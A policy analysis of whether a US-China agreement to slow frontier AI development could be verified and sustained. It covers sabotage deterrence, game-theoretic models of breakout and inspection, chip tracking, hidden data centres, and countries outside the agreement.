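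Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Rendall and colleagues, who cite them, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. A state might also recognise the danger too late if AI progress suddenly accelerated.

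Supporters can answer that sabotage only has to delay a project long enough for the other side to catch up or negotiate. Rendall and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a government might take the risk if a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Katzke and Futerman cite an AI war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This suggests that the threat could be real but might still fail to deter.

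The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* raises a different objection, that deterrence stops working once governments consider losing sovereignty worse than being destroyed. Such a government would be hard to frighten out of racing, and more likely to attack a rival that was about to win. If both rivals held this belief, their threats to attack would be more credible but less effective at slowing the race.

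Sabotage could replace a treaty's penalties, but each side would still have to know what the other was building. An innocent data centre could provoke an attack if it looked like part of a secret project. Deterrence is therefore more promising as a way to enforce limits that both governments already understand than as a substitute for agreeing on them.

### What leaders believe about losing control

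A government's choice depends on how much danger its leaders perceive, whether or not they are right. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that November. They also cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans believed AI posed risks to humanity.

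These examples are weak evidence about the American government in 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Rendall and colleagues report that his administration tried to dismiss all probationary staff in early 2025, including most federal employees working on AI. Trump has also called AI safety warnings a hoax, which suggests he has little concern about losing control of AI.

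His administration did restrict access to Anthropic's most powerful models, but mainly because it feared what hackers or foreign governments might do with them. Officials with that fear can keep a model secret and still train a better one. They would have a reason not to train it if they feared losing control of it.

Concern about AI may not be enough on its own to make a country slow down. Biden's officials worried about AI but still put staying ahead of China first. Perhaps they were worried enough to slow down if they could trust China to do the same, but lacked that trust.

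Chinese leaders speak more openly about the danger. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Xi Jinping and official safety guidance have since cited the risk of losing control of AI. But Chinese officials reportedly dismissed the same worry at the Geneva talks. Public warnings also require little sacrifice and support Beijing's claim to leadership in global AI governance.

China's apparent lack of interest in racing to superintelligence could mean that its leaders fear the technology, or only that they think it is a long way off. The difference matters because a government that had held back out of disbelief might begin to race if superintelligence started to look achievable. It would be better evidence of fear if Beijing made a leading Chinese company stop training a valuable model until it was safer.

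One unconcerned government can be enough to prevent a mutual slowdown. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, and C is 1 for Washington and 4 for Beijing. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer a joint pause, but it races too because pausing alone would leave it worse off. If Beijing's C were above 8.9, Beijing would pause and Washington would race alone.

A large American lead would change this. With a gap of 0.2, even a president whose C was only 1 would prefer pausing together to racing alone, unless he put the risk from racing below about 5%. He would have an 88% chance of winning anyway, so he could take his time. Trump claims a large lead but refuses to slow down. The simplest explanation is that he considers the risk very small, although he may also doubt that China would keep its side of a deal or that a pause would preserve the American lead.

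## How long could one side wait, and would cheating be caught in time?

Washington's two practical objections to a pause are that the United States would lose its lead and that China would cheat. The first depends on how long a country that stopped would stay ahead of one that carried on, and the second on whether it would discover a breakout early enough to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses one model to address both questions. The model is set in the same future period as his work on competing laboratories, so the months it gives are not counted from today.

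### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and catches up in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

Let G₀ be the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own monthly progress, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then catches up in

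T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of what the follower gains from diffusion to what it gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is close to zero, the follower catches up in about the time it was behind. The larger u is, the longer the halted leader stays ahead compared with its original lead.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.7 points a month, which puts it six months behind. Of that monthly gain, 13.3 points come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, so u is about 3.9. In the first six months after the leader stops, the follower closes 69 points. By then it has less left to copy, so the last 31 points take another six months.

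Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project as an input to his model, then calculated how important diffusion would have to be for it to be true. In his full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also think the nearest Chinese company would draw level roughly six months into an American pause.

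The leader can gain time by making its methods harder to copy or by restricting the follower's chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. He does not estimate the cost of either measure.

A leader is less likely to lose its lead by slowing down than by stopping. As long as it uses about 0.9% of its compute for capability research, the follower never quite overtakes it, because the follower has nothing left to copy once the two are level. But at that pace the lead shrinks almost to nothing, which leaves no time to react to a surprise.

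A one-sided pause could still reduce the risk substantially. If the leader spends the 12 months on safety research, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario falls from 80% to 29%, assuming the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%, because the follower goes on to build the same technology after doing less safety research.

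### What would deter a breakout

If both countries pause, neither gives up its position, and the pause can last longer than 12 months. But each would gain by cheating. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other races | 0.6 |

He builds these numbers from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries expect to share equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

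This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs inspections. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the honest country can restart its own programme. Its threat to do so is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Inspectors have to achieve that within the response window, which Gan defines as the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. In his main example restarting takes no time, so the window is 12 months at first. If w is the window and m the monthly rate at which inspectors discover a breakout, deterrence requires

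m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, that is 3.2% a month. A shorter window requires a higher rate.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by 27 times m in Gan's model. Pausing together gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, so neither will accept inspections that lower its payoff by more than 1.5. This limits the monitoring rate, m, to at most 1.5/27, or 5.6% a month. At this rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to make cheating unattractive. If they have less time, the inspections needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

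A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating a bad bet, but it may not reassure a defence ministry, because a government that cheated anyway would escape discovery about two times in three. To cut that to one time in ten, inspectors would need a 19% chance of discovering the cheating each month from the start, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### Why the response window shrinks

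During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out of the pause in the second year therefore starts from the same models with much more compute, and takes less time to reach the leader's position than if it had broken out earlier.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time after a breakout | Discovery rate needed | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
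|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% a month | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% a month | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% a month | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% a month | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would still accept the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. The gap between the two countries' models has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger. An inspection system that took ten months to find a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

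Other assumptions give different dates.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |

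Matching safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts for almost all of the planned 36 months. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause would end on schedule.

An agreement is harder when the two countries have similar amounts of compute. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the agreement could not begin unless inspections became cheaper. American chip controls may therefore give a pause more time to work.

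The model implies that a freeze on new compute would keep the window from shrinking. But a freeze would also preserve whatever advantage in chips the United States had at the start, which is what Beijing fears from a slowdown.

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate how an agreement works, and none of the dates is a forecast. He notes that there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. The results are also sensitive to the assumed risks. When he replaces his 10%, 20% and 40% with the much higher risks of racing in his own scenario, the leader is at first too afraid of a race to restart after a breakout, so its threat to do so is not credible. Safety research makes a race less dangerous over time, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a milder version of the scenario, a pause is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately.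 An agreement of this kind needs governments that fear a race enough to pay for inspections but would still race again after a breakout.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other passes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole 36 months overtakes the paused leader. But the leader then restarts with better research capacity and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to attack.

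### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

Inspectors would first have to find out how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them and their components. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

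Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

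Auditors can check some locations remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours, in which the auditor tells the owner where to point the camera, and surprise requests for the owner to send back particular chips. The tours use fairly established methods, while the return requests are new. Either check could reveal that a chip is missing but would not recover it.

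A government that wanted to cheat could stockpile chips before the agreement, buy smuggled ones, or keep some at a military base. Inspectors would then have to find the building. The next table shows what is visible from outside each site, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the site would need to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations if its chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow training runs up to that size, which is about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

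| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

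In a small test by a single researcher, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately hid it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives the same range for the number of chips it may take to train a frontier model.

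Electricity records are of limited help in catching cheating, because a 10-megawatt data centre draws power day and night, as do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines.

### Checking what declared data centres do

Inspectors could start visiting known data centres almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, although it needs many staff and cannot run continuously. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors permanent physical access to the chips. Their proposal would also ban groups of more than about 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need around five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the ban leaves a wide margin.

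An inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and most agreements would allow them to run the old one. Researchers are therefore looking for external signs of what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including periods when the chip was training a model while supposedly serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) examines the data passing between a cluster and the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust.

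A test on one chip is still far from a reliable system for monitoring a hall of 100,000 chips whose owner may be trying to deceive it. The owner could disguise forbidden work as permitted work or tamper with the equipment. Barnett adds that monitoring can fail even without tampering, because suspicion alone may destroy trust. As a last resort, both countries could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. That is simple to check, but it would also shut down services that people and companies depend on.

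Training records offer another check. Developers already log their experiments, and an agreement could require them to hand over the logs. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors could verify declared training by repeating some of it. Inspectors may also want proof of which data a developer used, but the methods for providing it need more work, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). A developer could falsify its records or omit a training run. To catch an omission, inspectors would have to account for the computing time on every large cluster, which would again require counting chips.

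### Watching the researchers

An agreement that limited only training would leave people free to invent better methods, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

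Scher describes 28 ways to check on research, some of which need no new technology. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and could interview researchers or station auditors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so a secret project that recruited many of the best might attract attention.

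Automated code review is less mature. An AI system would check a company's code for forbidden research, and inspectors would learn only whether it had found any. But the company might trick the AI or show it the wrong code. Signed statements from employees are cheap, but Scher thinks they would do little against a capable adversary.

A secret project with few chips might also try to do its final training run on a large, monitored cluster. Scher suggests that inspectors could review the code used there for methods nobody had seen before. This could expose the secret research even if nobody found the laboratory, unless the project had enough chips of its own for the final run.

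### Is a slowdown technically ready?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could begin a slowdown without inventing anything new. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already collect most of this information. An inspector who could see which jobs were using the most compute would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden training run.

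According to AI Frontiers, sceptics object that neither country would accept such access without technology to protect its secrets, and that this technology could not yet withstand a determined government. AI Frontiers responds that the secrets are already poorly protected, because researchers change jobs and publish their work, and foreign spies can probably steal much of the rest.

AI Frontiers' argument is a good one where known companies are concerned. Scher and colleagues also thought in 2025 that their proposed treaty, which relies on inspectors with physical access, would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. Anthropic already admits outside evaluators, although admitting officials chosen by Beijing would be a much bigger step.

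Verification is weakest against hidden projects. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors would find them by comparing chipmakers' sales records with declared compute, then checking satellite images and electricity use. But investigators may be unable to trace about a million chips, which suggests that this method would leave a serious gap. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Governments could probably verify a slowdown at the largest companies within months, but they cannot yet be confident of finding a state project designed to escape inspection.

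How much a hidden site matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the two governments only want to slow OpenAI and DeepSeek for a year, a hidden site with 10,000 chips is a tolerable risk. If either government believes that the first superintelligence would decide everything, it may consider that risk unacceptable.

### What inspections give away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why governments often refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. Inspections that reveal enough to show whether a country is cheating may also reveal things that would help its rival attack or outcompete it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

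An agreement is possible only if both sides can accept the same level of access. Suppose Washington wants at least a 60% chance of discovering a breakout, but Beijing thinks any access giving more than a 40% chance would expose too much. Then no inspection regime will work for both. If a new method revealed less for the same chance of discovery, Beijing might accept up to 70%, and the two could agree on a level between 60% and 70%.

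Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could allow more inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They regard the cost of inspectors and equipment as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. That casts doubt on Gan's dates, which depend heavily on the cost of monitoring. If inspections are cheap, their cost will not end the agreement at month 18.9, but fear of exposure might prevent it from starting. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not this fear.

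In Coe and Vaynman's account, the trade-off is worse when the restricted activity is small or looks like ordinary civilian work, and when it happens close to other secrets. Large training runs do fairly well on the first count because they need big, conspicuous buildings, but research does badly. The trade-off is also worse for secretive governments because they have more to hide from inspectors, so China would probably find the same inspections more threatening than the United States would.

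AI companies keep other valuable secrets. For example, a Chinese inspector with access to the logs of Anthropic's Mythos could learn of software flaws that would let China break into American computers. AI Frontiers' point that rivals can already steal trade secrets does not justify giving them that kind of access.

Inspections could also shorten the response window. If inspectors took the leader's methods home, a follower that later broke out would have more to copy. In the simple example of the 100-point gap, doubling the rate of diffusion would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.

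Methods that protect privacy could reduce these problems at known sites. A sensor that measures electric current does not need access to a company's code, and an automated reviewer could report a violation without showing inspectors the rest. But both countries would still have to trust that the equipment worked and contained no hidden means of spying. And if Washington suspected that a Chinese military base housed a secret data centre, inspectors would have to go inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so.

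### When less compute does more

A limit on compute becomes weaker as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree on how to measure this progress.

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, and an agreement caps training at 10<sup>24</sup>. If the requirement falls threefold each year, developers could train that system within the cap after 4.2 years; if it falls sixtyfold each year, after 13 months. The same trend makes hidden sites more useful. A project that needs 100,000 chips now would need only 10,000 after about two years at the slower rate, or seven months at the faster one. Beyond that point, it could start to disappear from satellite images.

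Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but inspectors would then have to watch many more data centres, including some used for harmless work. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow training runs a thousand times larger than the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Those higher caps would be easier to police but would give less protection against better algorithms.

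Restricting research could slow the fall in the compute requirement. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If the requirement then fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the cap in the example would last about 11 years. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret laboratory with a few chips could not easily tell which of its discoveries mattered. However, developers may learn to split one large training run among many small sites, each below the limit.

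In Gan's calculation, only growth in compute shortens the response window. If AI methods also improved during the pause, perhaps in universities or in countries outside the agreement, a breakout would succeed sooner than he calculates.

AI that can do research would make cheating harder to detect. A secret project would no longer have to recruit scientists who might talk to a journalist or fail to appear at an interview. It would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and Barnett doubts that a government could prove it had deleted every copy. Gan's pause begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. By then, some of the best ways to detect a breakout might no longer work, so an agreement reached earlier would be easier to verify.

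## Could a US-China slowdown hold if other countries kept building?

A slowdown that bound only the United States and China could probably hold for a year or two. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that if the two countries halted, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple years" unless the two governments also stopped work elsewhere. South Korea has gained on the leaders since then, so catching up may now take less time. A longer slowdown would require other countries to join, or the signatories to keep them from getting enough chips.

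### Three ways outsiders could undo an agreement

An outsider could overtake the signatories, but it would need experienced model developers, so the danger comes mainly from fast followers such as South Korea. A strict limit on the signatories would make overtaking them easier. Scher and colleagues propose capping training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the 1,000 B200 chips that the South Korean government gives each team in its national contest could perform in about 13 days. A team that exceeded the cap would not necessarily overtake the signatories, because they would keep the larger models they had already trained. But each new Korean model could narrow the gap, and the United States and China would have promised not to respond with better ones.

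Developers could also move to countries that have chips and electricity but few researchers of their own, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and continue forbidden work there. It might not take many people. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget for a frontier model. Barnett warns that researchers might move to countries that are hard to monitor or that refuse to cooperate. The risk is greatest where a local company owns the chips, because an Emirati company could hire whoever arrived, whereas an American company with a data centre in Abu Dhabi would still have to obey American law.

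A signatory might even want to move forbidden training abroad. While complying at home, it could pay for the training in a friendly country, where the project would look like ordinary foreign investment. It would need a partner with many chips and a government it trusted, and the United States has more such partners than China does. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, American companies are helping to build the Abu Dhabi campus, and South Korea is a treaty ally with its own AI laboratories. Beijing therefore has good reason to insist that any agreement cover America's allies. Washington would worry more about the data centres in South-East Asia where Chinese companies have already rented chips.

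Scher and colleagues try to close these loopholes with a rule that forbids members to fund, host, supervise or teach banned research anywhere. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would be breaking the agreement, but only if they had all signed it.

### Why a larger group is harder to hold together

Bringing outsiders into the agreement would remove some of these dangers, but every new member could also cheat. Suppose that n members share a gain G equally in each period. A member that defects takes the whole of G once, and cooperation then ends for good. Let d be the weight that a member gives to the next period compared with the present one. Staying in the agreement is worth

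(G/n)(1 + d + d² + …) = G / (n(1 − d)),

and defecting is worth G. The agreement holds only if

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Members | Lowest weight each must give the next period |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |

Most governments care enough about next year to pass these tests, but d also depends on whether they expect the agreement to survive until then. If there is a 25% chance each year that an election, a war or a technical advance will end it anyway, d cannot be higher than 0.75, which is enough for an agreement with three members but not for one with five.

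Faster detection helps because it shortens the time a defector enjoys the whole gain. If members could detect cheating within three months, the relevant period would be one quarter. The same 25% annual risk is about 7% a quarter, so d could be as high as 0.93, which is enough for 14 members.

The formula exaggerates the problem, partly because it assumes that members divide a fixed gain. Much of the benefit of a slowdown is a lower risk of catastrophe, and Americans would be no less safe if Portugal also benefited. If every member gets the full benefit no matter how many join, the required weight does not rise with n. Portugal also could not capture the whole gain by defecting. The number of members therefore matters most when they are capable developers competing for markets or power.

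In another respect, the formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that the other members can punish a defector by ending cooperation. That punishment would mean little to a country that had already gained a decisive advantage.

### How much outside competition could an agreement survive?

Gan's example of a mutual pause has only two countries. A pause is worth 2.5 to each of them, racing is worth 1.0, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. The calculations below, which are not Gan's, add other countries to his example.

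Suppose outsiders lower the value of the pause to C and change nothing else. If both countries still have 12 months to answer a breakout, the agreement can work only if

ln(2.2/(C − 1)) / 12 ≤ (C − 1) / 27.

The left side is the monthly rate of discovery needed to deter cheating, and the right side is the highest rate either country would pay for. They are equal when C is about 2.26. So if outsiders reduce the value of the pause by more than about 0.24, the agreement cannot work even on its first day.

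This is a small margin. If an outsider reaching the frontier would return everyone to a race worth 1.0, a 16% chance of an outsider getting there would be enough to lower the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.26.

That result assumes that outsiders do not affect the rewards of cheating, as if a cheater would always finish before they could compete. If outsiders would also reduce the gains from a successful breakout, cheating is less tempting and the agreement can survive more competition.

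| Effect of outsiders on the value of a breakout | Lowest workable value of the pause | Loss the agreement can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 0.24 |
| It falls by the same amount as the value of the pause | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Its advantage over racing shrinks in the same proportion as the pause's | 1.86 | 0.64 |

In the last row, an outsider's arrival would restart the race whether or not a signatory had cheated. The agreement could then hold as long as the chance of such an arrival was no more than 43%.

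Countries outside the agreement can still shorten it when they do less damage. If they reduce the value of the pause by only 0.1 and don't change the value of a breakout, inspectors need 8.7 months instead of 6.9. The agreement can hold only until about month 12, instead of month 18.9.

Outsiders could also make an agreement last longer if they made racing less attractive. If a race were worth 0.8 to each country instead of 1.0, and nothing else changed, the agreement could hold until about month 25. Outsiders that did the same damage in every outcome would not affect how long the agreement lasted. The most dangerous outsider for the agreement is therefore one that gains mainly because the leaders have stopped, such as a fast follower that could catch up only if they did.

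Partners abroad also weaken inspections. At the start of Gan's example, inspectors need a 3.2% chance of discovering a breakout each month, and neither country would accept a rate above 5.6%. If inspectors could not enter half of the places where a signatory might hide a project, they would need a rate of 6.4% in the other half to keep the same overall chance, which is more than either country would accept. Even this figure is optimistic, because a cheater would choose a country that inspectors could not enter.

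### Why outsiders might fail to take advantage

The signatories and their allies control the chips that outsiders need. An outsider could keep using its existing chips, but Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. Suppose a country loses half its chips over two years and cannot replace them. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, the country could still do 4.5 times as much with its remaining chips as it could with all of them at the start. If the annual improvement were only 1.5-fold, as Scher guesses it might be under a research ban, it could do 1.1 times as much. Cutting off chips could therefore nearly halt an outsider's progress, provided that methods also improved more slowly.

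Outsiders' progress probably would slow, because most entrants copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work. Gan's formula for catch-up time shows how much this might matter. Suppose an outsider starts 250 points behind instead of the 100 in the earlier example, copies at the same rate (13.3% of the gap each month), and adds only one point a month through its own research. It would close about 205 points in the first year but need roughly another 15 months for the last 45. If the signatories kept their models and methods secret enough to halve the rate of copying, catching up would take about three and a half years in all.

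An outsider's rapid early progress could therefore alarm the signatories more than it should. The assumptions fit India or the Gulf states better than South Korea, whose developers designed some of their models themselves. Secrecy would also have to begin early, because outsiders can keep using any method or open-weight model that developers have already published.

The arrival of a third power might even lead the first two to cooperate. In the contest described earlier, three equal rivals competing for a prize of 100 can each expect a profit of 11.1. If two of them keep the third out, those two can each expect 25. The US and China currently compete to supply newcomers, but both could lose a great deal if one of those newcomers became a serious rival.

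Keeping other countries out of the race would not make the United States or China slow down, since the two could agree to deny South Korea chips and still race each other. A joint effort to exclude newcomers would help a slowdown mainly by giving both governments experience in tracking chips together, but it would require them to treat some of their own partners as threats.

### How the proposals treat outsiders

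| Proposal | Who would sign first | What it would do about other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Invite them to join, deny chips to those that refuse, and use sanctions or force if they try to build superintelligence |
| Barnett | The United States and China, which would bring in their allies | Limit the spread of chips and chip-making equipment before any agreement exists |
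| Finke | NATO members and China | Press them to join, and let signatories leave if an outsider catches up |

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed terms. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sellers would have to assume that any sale to a non-member was forbidden. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter because it can supply a country with chips for many years. Even a member could buy it only if the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agreed that the buyer was unlikely to divert it or withdraw from the agreement. Non-members could still rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop these rentals if necessary.

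The draft encourages but does not require members to watch for dangerous projects in non-member countries. Scher and colleagues expect governments that fear superintelligence to do so anyway. This monitoring works only if governments share what they find, and an American agency that discovered a forbidden project in Britain might prefer not to report it.

Barnett is more concerned with what happens before governments decide to act. He thinks they could manage a few uncooperative countries through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force, but might be unable to track AI hardware if those countries acquired too much of it. He recommends selling computing time through large cloud companies instead of selling chips to many small buyers. He also wants new chips to report their location and stop working if they cannot. These measures would cost little now and would be much harder to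 introduce once the chips had spread.

He also warns that a deal built around Washington and Beijing depends on other countries following their lead. That becomes less likely as more countries develop advanced AI or avoid taking sides. The UAE uses American chips and has built an AI model on top of a Chinese one, and neither superpower could be sure of bringing it into an agreement.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that members be able to withdraw on four months' notice. He considers a case in which an outsider that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and has started building a data centre for them. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. In a sample of 86 international agreements, only 28% of the notice periods were that short or shorter.

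A signatory might have grounds to leave even without such a clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the rise of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would probably count. This argument would be harder to make if the treaty mentioned that possibility, since the parties would then have foreseen it.

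Scher and colleagues would require a member that wanted to leave to give 12 months' notice and to first give up its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. This would prevent an orderly withdrawal from becoming a breakout. But a government that feared an outsider would be unlikely to disarm before facing it, so it might break the agreement instead. Finke's four months are more realistic, although they would also make it easy for a government that had tired of the agreement to leave. It could help a partner outside the agreement reach the limit, then cite the partner's progress as its reason for leaving. A safer clause would not let a country leave because of progress by outsiders it had supplied.

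Finke's list of signatories includes NATO, whose members include the Netherlands, Britain and France but not South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or the Gulf states. His agreement would therefore leave out the entrant closest to the frontier and most of the countries that control chokepoints in Asia.

How much these gaps matter depends on how long the slowdown is meant to last. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) has the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its compute and let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres. If other countries needed only two years to catch up after the pause began, they could do so with three years of it left. A five-year pause would therefore have to cover South Korea and probably several other countries.

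Middle powers could also act before the superpowers do. Alex Amadori, Andrea Miotti and colleagues proposed in 2025 that these countries form a coalition and use trade restrictions to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have the most leverage because of their place in the chip supply chain.

Refusing to supply the most advanced lithography machines and chips would hurt the United States much more than China, because export rules already stop China from buying them. China might welcome that, but the United States could retaliate by withholding chip designs, software or military protection. Three of the four depend on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to use that leverage.

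They might be more useful as guarantors of an agreement between Washington and Beijing. If they promised to stop supplying any signatory that broke the agreement, a cheater would have to continue with the chips it already had. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which signatories place important AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if one of them withdrew. Neither superpower is likely to accept this soon, since both are trying to reduce their dependence on other countries.

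### Chips as a reward and a punishment

Scher and colleagues hope to attract members by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries are more likely to accept if refusing also has negative consequences. Suppose a country thinks it has a 10% chance of reaching the frontier, values getting there at 100, and would spend 4 on trying. Continuing to build is worth 6 to it, so it rejects an offer worth 5. If chip controls cut its chance to 5%, continuing is worth only 1, and it accepts the offer.

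Rewarding members with chips is risky because a member that received many could later leave and use them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the Executive Council limit how many chips are made each year. Renting computing power to members would be safer than selling them chips, but a government that wants AI sovereignty would value it less.

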